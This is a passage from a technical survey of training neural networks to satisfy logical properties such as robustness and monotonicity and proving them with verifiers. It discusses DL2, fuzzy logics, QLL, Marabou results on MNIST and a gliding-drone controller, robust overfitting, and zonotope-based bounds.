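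In the MNIST experiment above, Flinkow and colleagues used larger balls and a much stricter limit. Training with DL2 raised constraint security from 0.49% to 92.38% but lowered accuracy from 99.30% to 96.96%, so the network misclassified more than four times as many digits. Training with a fuzzy logic, in which statements have truth values between 0 and 1, reached almost the same security (92.18%), but accuracy fell to 86.27%.

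In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan also ran a verifier, Marabou. They checked strong classification robustness on MNIST, a different property from the one behind the 92.38% figure, on networks trained with ε = 0.4. They gave Marabou 30 seconds for each of 500 random images.

| Training | Accuracy | Security | Verified, ε = 0.2 | Verified, ε = 0.3 | Verified, ε = 0.4 |
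|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 96.50% | 79.68% | 0.68% | 0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 93.07% | 100% | 92.98% | 55.29% | 20.51% |
| Fuzzy logic | 94.87% | 100% | 92.70% | 52.16% | 9.22% |

Verified satisfaction falls steeply as the balls grow, even though the attack found no violation in either of the two networks trained on the property. The percentages also overstate the share of images for which the property was proved. The 20.51% is 73 proofs out of 356 images, which suggests that the calculation left out 144 images on which the verifier timed out. Out of all 500 images, DL2's results would be 76.8%, 36.6% and 14.6%.

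If the 356 images are those on which Marabou reached an answer, it found counterexamples around the other 283. The attack had missed these counterexamples even though it only had to search a ball around a known image. A search over a box covering much of the domain is unlikely to do better.

### Training and verifying with one formula

Some of the gap between attack and proof comes from the loss. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026), an engineer writes the property once, and the same formula provides both the training loss and the verifier's query. The logic, called QLL, gives a negative value to a statement that holds with a margin and a positive value to one that fails. The gradient therefore doesn't vanish once the property holds, so PGD can still move towards a nearby violation.

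In the spike example, this means using f(x) − 0.5 without cutting it off at zero. A search can then succeed from anywhere on the spike, so the starting points that work cover 2% of the box instead of 1%, and the chance of success with 80 restarts rises from 55% to 80%. The new loss makes no difference on the flat part of the function.

QLL combines two statements with values a and b as follows:

a and b: (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

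a or b: −(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)).

As p grows, these formulas approach the exact translations, which are the larger and the smaller of the two values. With an exact maximum, only the worse of the two statements affects training, whereas the smooth version gives both some influence.

This approximation causes a small error near the boundary. With p = 5, if both statements hold with value −0.1, the formula for "and" gives about +0.04, which falsely indicates a violation. If both fail with value 0.1, the formula for "or" gives about −0.04, and a real violation is missed. The sign of the loss is guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of infinite p. Training therefore uses an approximation of the property that the verifier checks exactly.

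Flinkow and colleagues compared QLL with other logics, using five training runs for each. The table shows the percentages for constraint security and verified satisfaction, always with the same ε for training, attack and proof.

| Property | DL2 security | DL2 verified | QLL security | QLL verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, true label above a threshold, ε = 0.1 | 100.0 | 24.2 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
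| MNIST, true label highest, ε = 0.2 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 67.7 | 46.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no confusion of clothing and footwear, ε = 0.1 | 99.8 | 31.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 |
| Photographs of dice, exactly one of each pair of opposite faces, ε = 4/255 | 90.0 | 3.2 | 51.5 | 14.7 |

The formula in the first row contains no "and" or "or", so the difference between 24.2% and 93.4% must come from how the loss treats a property that already holds. STL, an older logic whose loss also continues below zero, scored 93.4% on the same test. In the other rows, the smoother "and" and "or" also affect the scores, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

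A network's security was a poor predictor of whether it could be verified. In the second row's setting, several networks trained with fuzzy logics resisted more than 92% of attacks, but the verifier did not prove any of them robust around any test image. The results also varied widely between runs: the 46.0% figure had a standard deviation of 23.2 points. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative because the networks and datasets are small.

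In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) prove that e raised to the power of minus the loss equals a graded measure of how well the network satisfies the formula. This gives a meaning to losses that are small but not zero. They consider the older guarantee for DL2, that the loss is exactly zero if and only if the property holds, of little use because the loss never reaches exactly zero in practice. The new theorem covers only formulas without "for all", so a low loss at the inputs PGD has tried does not guarantee that the property holds in the rest of the region, and establishing that requires a proof over the region.

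### A controller for a gliding drone

All of these experiments used balls around images. Two 2025 papers applied the methods to a drone controller with six inputs, and to properties that refer to physical positions. The drone is a few centimetres across, imitates the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, and steers by shifting its centre of mass. It should glide along the line y = −x, where x is the horizontal position and y the height. The network receives x, y, two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change. Its output, the position of the centre of mass, ranges from 0.181 to 0.193, and values of 0.187 or more tip the nose down. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) obtained the training data by recording 24 decisions of a conventional controller in each of nine simulated flights.

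Flinkow and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons on four properties, using 50 rounds of PGD and 80 restarts. The table shows constraint security, with only the best result where they tried several fuzzy logics.

| Property | Data only | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 34.38% | 98.44% | 98.44% |
| Close to the line at a suitable angle: intermediate output | 0% | 95.31% | 85.94% |
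| Just above the line, pitching down and moving fast: pitch up | 0% | 95.31% | 92.19% |
| Close to the line: Lipschitz robustness with L = 0.3 | 0% | 71.88% | 93.75% |

The networks became less accurate. Their typical error was 3% of the output range after ordinary training, 5.5% with DL2 on the first property and 18% with fuzzy logic on the last. Every security figure is a multiple of 1/64, so the test set probably had only 64 examples, in which case one example changes a score by 1.6 points.

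The properties also differ from what an engineer would want to specify. "Far above the line" relates height to horizontal position, so it describes a slanted region, but the framework accepts only boxes. Flinkow and colleagues therefore took the horizontal position from a training example. For an example at x = 10, the condition becomes y ≥ −8. Their definition does not fix the horizontal position of the input being tested, so it also covers a drone at x = 1 and y = −8. That drone is seven metres below the line and should pitch up, yet the property requires it to pitch down. The third property, as printed, covers only forward velocities of at most −0.3, but the listed range starts at 0.97. Kessler and colleagues apply the bound to the other velocity, which makes more sense.

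Kessler and colleagues kept the slanted regions, which Marabou can handle, and tried to prove the properties. They compared a network trained only on data with an adversarially trained one of the same structure. The adversarial method searched the ε-ball around each training point for the steepest change in output and added the largest slope to the loss. They also tested networks trained with DL2 and with Gödel fuzzy logic.

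With ε = 0.001 and a permitted output change of 0.1, Marabou verified local robustness at 98.5% of training points for the plain network and 99.7% for the adversarially trained one. With a permitted change of 0.01, the figures fell to 17.0% and 23.9%. At ε = 0.01, most checks of the plain network timed out.

Kessler and colleagues set the permitted change to L*/ε, where L* is a chosen constant, so the limit becomes looser as the ball shrinks. Many of their perfect scores come from settings that allow a change of 1 or more, which excludes almost nothing if the outputs are scaled from 0 to 1. The printed specification also appears to compare the network's output with the recorded training output instead of with the network's output at the training point, so some of the failures may be errors of fit.

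For the global properties, which cover every input within the range of the training data, Kessler and colleagues looked for the smallest distance from the line at which a proof succeeded. Marabou could prove "pitch down when far above the line" for the plain network only beyond a distance of 46. The distance was 30 with either adversarial training or DL2, and 27 with the Gödel logic. Property-driven training had aimed for a distance of 2. For the opposite property, "pitch up when far below the line", the distance was 42 for all four networks. The researchers say that regions this wide make the guarantee useless in real applications.

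The numbers look even worse next to the input ranges that Flinkow and colleagues list for this controller. Horizontal positions run from 0.48 to 41.71 and heights from −41.68 to 4.20, so no permitted position is more than 45.91 above the line or 41.20 below it. If Kessler and colleagues used the same ranges, 46 and 42 are the first whole-number distances at which no inputs remain to check. The plain network would then have no guarantee on either side of the line, and the other three would have none below it. The proofs at 30 and 27 cover about 7% and 9% of the permitted combinations of position and height, all in the corner farthest above the line, where a drone that roughly follows the line would seldom fly.

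The improvement from 46 to 30 suggests that searching around training points had some effect far from them, but it doesn't establish that such effects are reliable. Comparisons with the DL2 and Gödel networks are less certain because Kessler and colleagues mention differences in network structure and unresolved solver problems. A property requiring an intermediate output near the line failed at every distance for both networks they tested. The property about pitching up succeeded for all four networks.

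Even a proof about the controller's output would not show where the drone goes, so Kessler and colleagues used another tool, CORA, to calculate every position the simulated drone could reach from a range of starting heights. With CORA, they could prove that the drone would be within 2 of the line after 20 seconds when it used the adversarially trained network, but not when it used the plain one. The adversarially trained network may have done better partly because it fit the data more closely. The result also covers very few starting conditions, because only the initial height varied, from 1.43 to 4.29, while the other five quantities were fixed. When the researchers let more of them vary, the calculated region grew until the computation failed.

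## Whether satisfaction near training points extends to unseen inputs

Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1 that computes

f(x) = x − 2·max(0, x − 0.2) + 2·max(0, x − 0.3).

Suppose the output of a network f on the domain [0, 1] should never fall as x rises. The training points are 0, 0.5 and 1, and an engineer checks monotonicity within a radius of 0.1 around each one. The function has slope 1 in all three balls, so it passes. Between 0.2 and 0.3, however, its slope is −1, with f(0.2) = 0.2 and f(0.3) = 0.1. Doubling the radius to 0.2 still doesn't expose the violation, although the balls then cover 80% of the domain.

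How much the violation matters depends on which inputs the network later receives. If they cluster tightly around 0, 0.5 and 1, as the training data did, the network may never receive an input between 0.2 and 0.3. If the property must hold at every input in the domain, the network fails. If the input distribution shifts so that most inputs fall between 0.2 and 0.3, the violation matters nearly all the time. "Unseen inputs" can therefore mean new samples from the training distribution, the rest of the input domain, or inputs that arrive after the distribution has shifted. The guarantees are strongest for new samples from the training distribution, but even there they cover most inputs rather than all.

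### When finitely many checks cover the whole domain

One condition settles all three cases at once. Let g(x) be the margin by which the property holds at x, with negative values where it fails. For the rule that an output must not exceed 0.5, for example, g(x) = 0.5 − f(x). Suppose that g is at least m at every checked point, that every input in the domain lies within r of a checked point, and that g has Lipschitz constant K over the domain. Moving from a checked point to any input within r of it changes g by at most K·r, so

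g(x) ≥ m − K·r for every x in D.

If K·r ≤ m, the property holds throughout the domain.

For the spike function from the previous section, max(0, 1 − 10·|x − 7|) on the interval from 0 to 10, the margin is 0.5 outside the spike and has Lipschitz constant 10, so r can be at most 0.05. A hundred points, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 9.95, are enough to cover the interval. At 6.95 and 7.05 the output is exactly 0.5 and the margin is zero, so the condition fails and the check correctly gives no certificate. A search with 80 random restarts would miss the violation about 20% of the time, even with a loss that isn't cut off at zero.

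The constant K has to bound the function's slope over the whole domain. An estimate made only near the data may be too low, because the function may be steeper elsewhere. The argument therefore reaches a global guarantee by combining local checks with this global bound.

The natural margin for monotonicity is the derivative, but in ReLU networks derivatives jump. In the opening example the derivative drops from 1 to −1 at x = 0.2, so no finite K exists, and a dip can fit between checked points however close together they are. Networks built from smooth functions avoid this problem. Another solution is to prove monotonicity inside balls that together cover the domain. Any line along the chosen input then passes from ball to ball, and since the output never falls within a ball, it can't fall along the line. This approach works less well for standard robustness, because the outputs at two points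 in the same ball may each differ from the centre's output by δ, and so from each other by 2δ.

*GC-ART* (2026) learns curves that adjust the brightness of images, and these curves should never fall. Training penalises any drop between neighbouring points on a grid of 32 brightness levels, but the paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee monotonicity everywhere. With one input, the gaps in the grid are only about 0.03 wide, but an equally fine grid for five inputs would need more than 33.5 million points.

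A coarser grid with r = 0.1 needs one point for each of the cubes counted in the first section, or 5ᵈ points in d dimensions. That is 3,125 points for five inputs and about 10⁵⁴⁸ for an MNIST image. The 60,000 training images could cover the 784-dimensional cube only if r were at least about 0.49, which would limit K to about 2m. Since no two images are more than 1 apart, the margin could then vary by at most about 2m over the entire domain.

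Few useful classifiers are that flat. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that a network without training errors must be steep wherever two training points with different labels lie close together. If two such points are 0.2 apart and a score rises from 0 to 1 between them, its slope must reach at least 5.

### New samples from the same distribution

The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning describes when a function that fits a sample will also do well on new samples from the same distribution. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extend it to learning under constraints. The goal is to minimise the average data loss subject to

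ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ c for almost every (x, y) in the distribution,

where ℓ measures the violation and "almost every" allows exceptions with total probability zero. Training can only enforce the constraint at N samples. Chamon and Ribeiro prove that if

N ≥ C · (v + log(1/α)) / η²,

then with probability at least 1 − α the trained function satisfies the constraint on all but a share η of the distribution. C is a fixed constant, and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the functions under consideration can label in every possible way. The number of samples grows in the same way as for learning without constraints.

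The formula is more useful for seeing how data needs grow than for calculating them. With v = 1,000, η = 1% and α = 5%, it gives about ten million samples, multiplied by C. The engineer can get a better bound by checking new samples. If a verifier proved the property in the ball around every one of 10,000 new samples, the engineer could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of further samples have a violation in their ball, whatever the size of the network. Casadio and colleagues verified a Fashion-MNIST network around all 200 test images, which gives a corresponding bound of 1.5% if the 200 were a random sample.

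Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem does not fully cover the training methods of the previous section. It applies to a constraint on the output at the sample itself. For a property of a whole ball, the loss at x becomes the worst violation anywhere in the ball, and the set of these losses can be much richer than v indicates. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best function that meets the constraint at every sample, which is hard with a neural network.

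Another problem with a penalty is that training can trade violations for accuracy. Ordinary learning theory bounds the weighted sum of data loss and property loss on new samples, but that sum can be low even when the network violates the property. Chamon and Ribeiro instead give the constraint at each sample its own weight, called a multiplier. Training minimises the total loss over the network's weights while maximising it over the multipliers, so a multiplier tends to grow while the constraint fails at its sample.

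Even when only a small share of inputs violate a constraint, some of the violations may be large. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a one-variable problem, which is to choose θ as close to 1 as possible, subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x drawn from a distribution on [0, 1]. Since x can be arbitrarily close to 0, the correct solution is θ = 0. Training on N samples sets θ to the smallest of them.

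For any continuous distribution, the share of new values below the smallest of N samples is around 1/N. The largest violation is about as large as the smallest sample. If x is uniformly distributed, that is also around 1/N. But if values near 0 are extremely rare, with the probability of a value below x equal to e^(1 − 1/x), the smallest sample is typically about 1/(1 + ln N). Increasing N from a thousand to a million then makes violations about a thousand times rarer but only roughly halves the largest one, from 0.13 to 0.07.

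Boero and colleagues conclude that no single rate of convergence holds for every distribution, even when the average losses converge at the usual speed. They trace the problem to the multipliers. The ideal multiplier at a point is the effect of the constraint there on the best achievable loss, divided by the probability of sampling that point. In the example, only the constraint at x = 0 matters, and samples almost never come close to it, so the multiplier is infinite. They fix this by capping the multipliers, which is equivalent to allowing violations with a fixed penalty per unit. This restores a rate of convergence, but for a relaxed version of the property.

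They also tested the approach on a network that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a coding task. The tasks came from two collections, MBPP and HumanEval, with far fewer from HumanEval. Training required the loss to stay below a limit at every sample. On test data, nearly all losses stayed below 1.5, meaning the network gave the true answer a probability of at least 22%, so the constraint carried over to most new samples. With capped multipliers, accuracy on HumanEval was 10.0% higher than after ordinary training, while accuracy on MBPP was 0.7% lower, so the constraint helped most where data were scarce.

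### Why robust accuracy carries over less well

The best-studied local property is classification robustness, which requires the correct label throughout the ball around each data point. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning robustness can take many more samples than learning ordinary accuracy.

Their model has two equally likely classes, +1 and −1. An input of class y equals y·θ plus noise, where θ is an unknown vector whose d coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). This is much larger than the signal in any single coordinate, but a classifier that combines all d coordinates can easily tell the classes apart. One labelled example is enough to build a classifier with an error of at most 1%. Multiplying the example by its label gives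 a vector w, and the classifier outputs +1 for a new input x when the sum of all wᵢxᵢ is positive.

An attacker who can change every coordinate by ε can exploit the noise in w. For a typical input of class +1, the sum is about d, and the attacker can lower it by ε times the sum of all |wᵢ|. After one example, |wᵢ| is around σ, so the attack subtracts about εσd and succeeds once ε exceeds 1/σ. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in w to σ/√n, so the classifier withstands the attack once n exceeds roughly ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

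Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough, up to a constant factor. They also prove that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d, no learning algorithm can do much better than always giving the same answer. At a fixed ε, raising the number of inputs d from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the number of examples needed by about ten, while a single example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. *Does Order Matter* (2026) surveys the literature and reports that bounds on robust error for new samples still unavoidably get worse with dimension unless the data have additional structure.

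Such structure can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. If every coordinate is either −1 or +1, rounding each one to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds its input first once again needs only one example. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is comparatively easy on MNIST, whose images are almost black and white. Adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robust training, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

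Their CIFAR-10 network fitted the training images even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but 47% with one, about 50 points lower than on attacked training images. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy under attack kept improving with more data well after ordinary accuracy had levelled off.

These results concern predicting the correct label throughout a ball. Standard robustness and monotonicity don't refer to labels, and a constant function satisfies both everywhere. A shortage of data can therefore mean that satisfying these properties reduces accuracy, but it can't make them impossible to satisfy.

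Another possible explanation is that the classes lie too close together. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested this by measuring the distance between each training image and the nearest one with a different label. The table shows the smallest such distance and the results of adversarial training. The training accuracies are calculated by adding the paper's reported gaps to its test accuracies.

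| Dataset | ε | Closest pair with different labels | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (larger network) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 99.95% | 98.03% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 90.48% | 82.25% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 79.91% | 54.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 93.45% | 43.51% |

Every distance between images with different labels is more than 2ε, so the ε-balls around them never overlap. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, this is true only after removing a few duplicate or very noisy images. Separation doesn't explain the gaps between training and test images. The closest pair is 7.4ε apart on MNIST and 6.8ε apart on CIFAR-10, but the gap is 2 points on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10.

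Yang and colleagues prove that separation is enough for an ideal classifier to exist. Suppose that any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Give each class the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible input of class i) / r,

and choose the class with the lowest score. At an input of the true class, that class scores 0 and every other class at least 2. Moving by r changes each score by at most 1, so the true class still has the lowest score, or at worst ties for it at the very edge of the ball. This classifier is perfectly accurate and robust, but building it requires knowing every possible input of every class, including those that no training set contains.

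*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a robust classifier can exist without being learnable from the available data. In its construction, the sign of one fragile feature always gives the label, so an accurate classifier is easy to learn. The other features also determine the label and are much harder to disturb, but the rule connecting them to the label changes from one distribution to another, so a learner has to work it out from examples.

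Yang and colleagues reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under attack by combining dropout with TRADES. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and TRADES is a form of adversarial training with a separate penalty for changes in the output. On SVHN the gap fell from 23.88 percentage points to 5.97. Accuracy under attack on test images rose from 58.12% to 63.24%. But most of the reduction came from a worse fit to the training images, where accuracy under attack dropped from 82.00% to 69.21%, so a small gap is a poor goal in itself.

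### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, longer training seldom hurts performance on new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training it often does. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and measured its error under a ten-step PGD attack. The error on test images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the learning rate was first reduced at epoch 100. With further training, the network became more robust on the training images but less robust on the test images, and its final test error was 51.4%.

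The same thing happened on the other datasets, where the table shows test error under attack for perturbations measured by the maximum norm.

| Dataset | ε | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Plain adversarial training with early stopping matched TRADES, which had seemed a substantial advance when it reported an error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They also tried weight penalties, several kinds of data augmentation, smoother training schedules and networks of different sizes, but none was clearly better than stopping early. Extra unlabelled data was a partial exception, since it produced better networks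 at some points in training, but its results were very uneven.

The lowest errors in the table are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues selected them using the test images. An engineer would need a separate validation set to make that selection. The lesson for property-driven training is that a falling property loss around the training points doesn't show that the property is spreading to new points, where it may even be getting worse. The engineer has to measure the property around held-out points during training.

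*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training, and reports that early stopping and averaging the weights from different stages of training only partly relieve it. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyses theoretically when it can be avoided in a two-layer vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. When the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbations are small enough, the network can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still have a small error on attacked test data. This no longer holds for larger perturbations. So a network can fit the ball around every training point and still be robust on new samples, but only under conditions that are difficult to check for real images.

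### The rest of the domain

An engineer who wants a property to hold away from the data can train for it there. Checking monotonicity requires no labels, so training can penalise violations at inputs whose correct output is unknown. Borghesi, Baldo and colleagues (2020) use this to make up for scarce data in *Injective Domain Knowledge in Neural Networks for Transprecision Computing*. Their networks predict how much error a program makes when it stores its variables with fewer bits. More bits should normally mean less error, but numerical instability produces exceptions, and these stand out in datasets of at most 5,000 examples. Borghesi and colleagues therefore generate additional inputs and penalise violations of monotonicity there too.

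In Chamon and Ribeiro's theory, a constraint can have a different distribution from the data loss. The guarantee then covers all but a small share of the distribution from which the constraint points were drawn. If those points are drawn uniformly from the domain, violations can occupy only a small share of its volume. In high dimensions, though, that small share could still contain most of the inputs the network will receive in use.

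Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Not Too Close and Not Too Far*, a workshop paper from 2021, compared different choices of constraint points directly. They added the penalty

γ · E[ sum over the monotone inputs i of max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)² ]

with γ = 10,000, and computed the average E at one of three kinds of points. Some networks had the penalty at the training points and others at uniformly random points in the domain. For the remaining networks, Monteiro and colleagues pooled training points with random points, drew pairs from the pool, and chose a random point on the line between the two members of each pair.

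In high dimensions, nearly all uniformly random points lie close to the edge of the domain, while real data may lie well inside. In an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, the share of the volume farther than r from the centre is 1 − rⁿ, so with n = 100, more than 99% of random points are farther than 0.95 from the centre. Moving each random point a random fraction of the way to the centre spreads the points' distances from it almost evenly, which is the reason for using mixtures.

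Monteiro and colleagues generated data with 100 to 500 inputs, a fifth of which should be monotone. All the data lay in a lower-dimensional part of the input space. The table shows the percentage of points at which at least one monotone input had a negative slope. The training and test points come from different distributions.

| Where training applied the penalty | Random points, 100 inputs | Shifted test points, 100 inputs | Random points, 500 inputs | Shifted test points, 500 inputs |
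|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 99.90 | 99.99 | 93.98 | 90.01 |
| Random points | 0.00 | 3.49 | 0.02 | 19.90 |
| Training points | 1.30 | 0.36 | 9.25 | 5.57 |
| Mixtures | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

Penalising violations only at the training points greatly reduced violations far from those points. With 100 inputs, violations at random points fell from nearly 100% to 1.30%. This is consistent with the drone controller result, where training around the data also improved behaviour at a distance. But the effect weakened as the number of inputs grew, and at 400 and 500 inputs more than 9% of random points still violated the property.

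A low rate of violations by volume can mislead. Networks with 500 inputs that were penalized at random points violated monotonicity at only 0.02% of random points but at 19.90% of test points. Networks penalized at mixtures had few violations at either kind of point, and none of the penalties consistently reduced accuracy. *Monotonicity Regularization* (2022), which develops the same approach, concludes that the choice of penalty determines where in the input space a network is monotone, and that earlier methods achieved monotonicity only in a small volume.

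The comparison somewhat favors the mixtures, because the pairs they combine come from the training points and the random points that also served as a test. More importantly, Monteiro and colleagues measured violations at sampled points and did not search for them, so the figures correspond to constraint accuracy, not constraint security. A score of 0.00% on 10,000 random points suggests that violations fill less than about 0.03% of the volume. There could still be a violation the size of the dip in the opening example, since in 500 dimensions it could occupy a negligible volume.

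The more recent penalty in *DIM* (Salim, Yu and Zhao, 2025) has a different weakness, which is that it uses only the points in each training batch. For every input that should be monotone, *DIM* fits a straight line to the network's predictions. It then sorts the batch by prediction and penalises each step at which the prediction rises by less than the line does.

As printed, this procedure doesn't measure monotonicity. Take three points with x = 0, 1 and 2, and predictions 2, 1 and 0. The fitted line has slope −1 and passes through all three predictions, so the network is not penalized even though its output falls at every step. Predictions of 0, 3 and 4 never fall, but the network is penalized because the fitted line rises by 2 per step and the last prediction rises by only 1. The procedure favors straight lines, whether they slope up or down. It may still smooth out dips when the data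 have a clear upward trend.

Salim and colleagues report that modest penalties consistently made predictions more accurate on artificial data and on 67,498 origin-destination pairs for ride-hailing trips in Chicago. They held out a random fifth of each dataset for testing. Accuracy gains on such a test set are evidence about new samples from the same distribution, and they could occur even if the network were not monotone anywhere else in the domain.

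### After the distribution shifts

A guarantee for one distribution gives some protection under another if the two overlap enough. If violations have a probability of at most η, and the shift makes no set of inputs more than k times as likely, then violations have a probability of at most k·η after the shift. With the bound of 0.03% from 10,000 verified samples, a shift with k = 100 still keeps the probability of violations to at most 3%. But if inputs start to arrive from a region where the old distribution had none, no finite k exists and the bound no longer applies. In the opening example, every input from a new source between 0.2 and 0.3 would fall in the violating region.

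Monteiro and colleagues' experiment shows how penalties applied at different points perform under one such shift. The penalty at the training points kept violations at the test points below 0.6% with 100, 200 and 400 inputs, but violations rose to 5.57% with 500. With the penalty at random points, violations rose steadily from 3.49% with 100 inputs to 19.90% with 500. Using a mixture of training and random points kept violations below 0.5% for every number of inputs.

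The shift also affected monotonicity much less than accuracy. In Monteiro and colleagues' test with 500 inputs and mixtures, the typical prediction error rose about elevenfold, from 0.012 on validation data to 0.134 on the shifted test data, but only 0.42% of the test points violated monotonicity. Since the data were artificial, it is hard to tell how far this result applies to real shifts.

Properties that depend on labels extend less well to unseen inputs. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) studies models that match images with text descriptions, and so can recognise classes for which they had no training images. After adversarial training on one group of classes, a model was less robust on new classes than on the original ones. For an existing method called APT, this gap appeared across a range of learning rates and from 50 to 200 training epochs, so an unlucky choice of settings does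 not explain it.

The paper's own method, ADAPT, is also less accurate on new classes than on the original ones. Averaged over 11 datasets with ε = 4/255, it correctly classified 60.04% of images from the original classes without an attack and 27.48% under a PGD attack. On new classes, it correctly classified 38.98% without an attack and 15.65% under PGD. An attack designed specifically against ADAPT lowered its accuracy on new classes further, to 13.66%.

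Accuracy under PGD is lower on the new classes than on the original ones mostly because the model misclassifies more of the new images even without an attack. Of the images it classified correctly without an attack, 46% also withstood PGD in the original classes and 40% did in the new ones. If that share had stayed at 46%, accuracy under PGD on the new classes would have been about 17.8% instead of 15.65%. Weaker resistance to small changes therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the drop.

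## Proving a property over the whole domain and repairing violations

Proving that a property holds takes a verifier, a program that reasons about all the inputs in a region at once. An attack such as PGD can only show that a property fails. Verifiers can usually handle only much smaller networks over a whole domain than in balls around data points, because the region is larger and properties such as monotonicity also involve two inputs. When a proof fails, engineers can use the verifier's results to retrain the network.

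### Bounding the output over a box

A small network that Athavale and colleagues use as an example in their 2026 paper shows how a verifier works. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons, and the output

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes intervals through the layers. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 1. After the ReLU step the two ranges are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1, so the output lies between 0 and 3. This range is guaranteed to contain every possible output, but it is too wide, because the true maximum is 2. The first neuron reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and the second reaches 1 only when x₂ = 0. Interval arithmetic adds the two maxima anyway, because it does not track that both neurons depend on the same x₂.

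A zonotope keeps that record. Write x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5a and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. Linear layers turn such expressions into other expressions of the same kind, with no loss of precision. The first neuron's input is 1 + 0.5a + 0.5b, which is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second neuron's input, z = 0.5a − 0.5b, can have either sign. No linear expression equals max(0, z) over the whole range, but max(0, z) always lies in the strip between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. The verifier writes this strip as 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25c, where c is a new variable between −1 and 1. The output becomes

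1.25 + 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.25c,

which lies between 0 and 2.5. (Athavale and colleagues print a strip twice as tall. It also contains the ReLU, but it brings the upper bound back to 3.)

To prove that the output never exceeds 2.2, the verifier has to divide the problem and bound each part separately. It can cut the square into strips of width w along x₂. Interval arithmetic then gives an upper bound of 2 + w, so five strips of width 0.2 are enough. It can also split the problem by whether the second neuron is on or off. The output is 2x₁ when x₁ − x₂ is positive and x₁ + x₂ otherwise. Neither can exceed 2, so these two cases give the exact maximum.

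This procedure, known as branch and bound, continues until the verifier proves the property for every part or finds a real counterexample. Because the bounds are too wide, the verifier may also report a violation that no real input produces. Running the network on the suggested input shows that the violation is false, and the verifier then splits the problem further.

The example also shows why large regions are harder to verify. In the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.2), x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.1 and 0.5, so the second neuron is always on, and the zonotope gives the exact output range, 0.8 to 1.2. Over the whole square, the same neuron can be on or off. If k neurons can switch, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons, that could be more than 10⁹⁰. Many combinations never occur, and good bounds rule out large groups of them at once. But each neuron that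 can switch adds error to the bounds, and later layers can magnify it.

### Treating two inputs as one

Most verifiers check properties of a single input. To check a property of two inputs, Athavale and colleagues (2024) use self-composition, a technique from ordinary program verification. They place two copies of the network side by side and treat the pair (x, x′) as one input and (f(x), f(x′)) as one output. A pair that violates the original property is then a single counterexample for the doubled network.

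Boetius and Leue turn this into a general format by adding two small auxiliary networks. The first takes numbers from a box and produces the inputs that the property compares. The copies of the main network process these inputs. The second auxiliary network combines all the inputs and outputs into one number, which is non-negative exactly when the property holds for them. An ordinary verifier only has to prove that this number is non-negative over the whole box. The engineer sets the auxiliary networks' weights by hand instead of training them, so that they represent the property exactly.

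For monotonicity in coordinate i, the first auxiliary network can take one value for each of the other coordinates and two values, s and t, for coordinate i. It produces two inputs that agree everywhere else:

x = (…, min(s, t), …) and x′ = (…, max(s, t), …).

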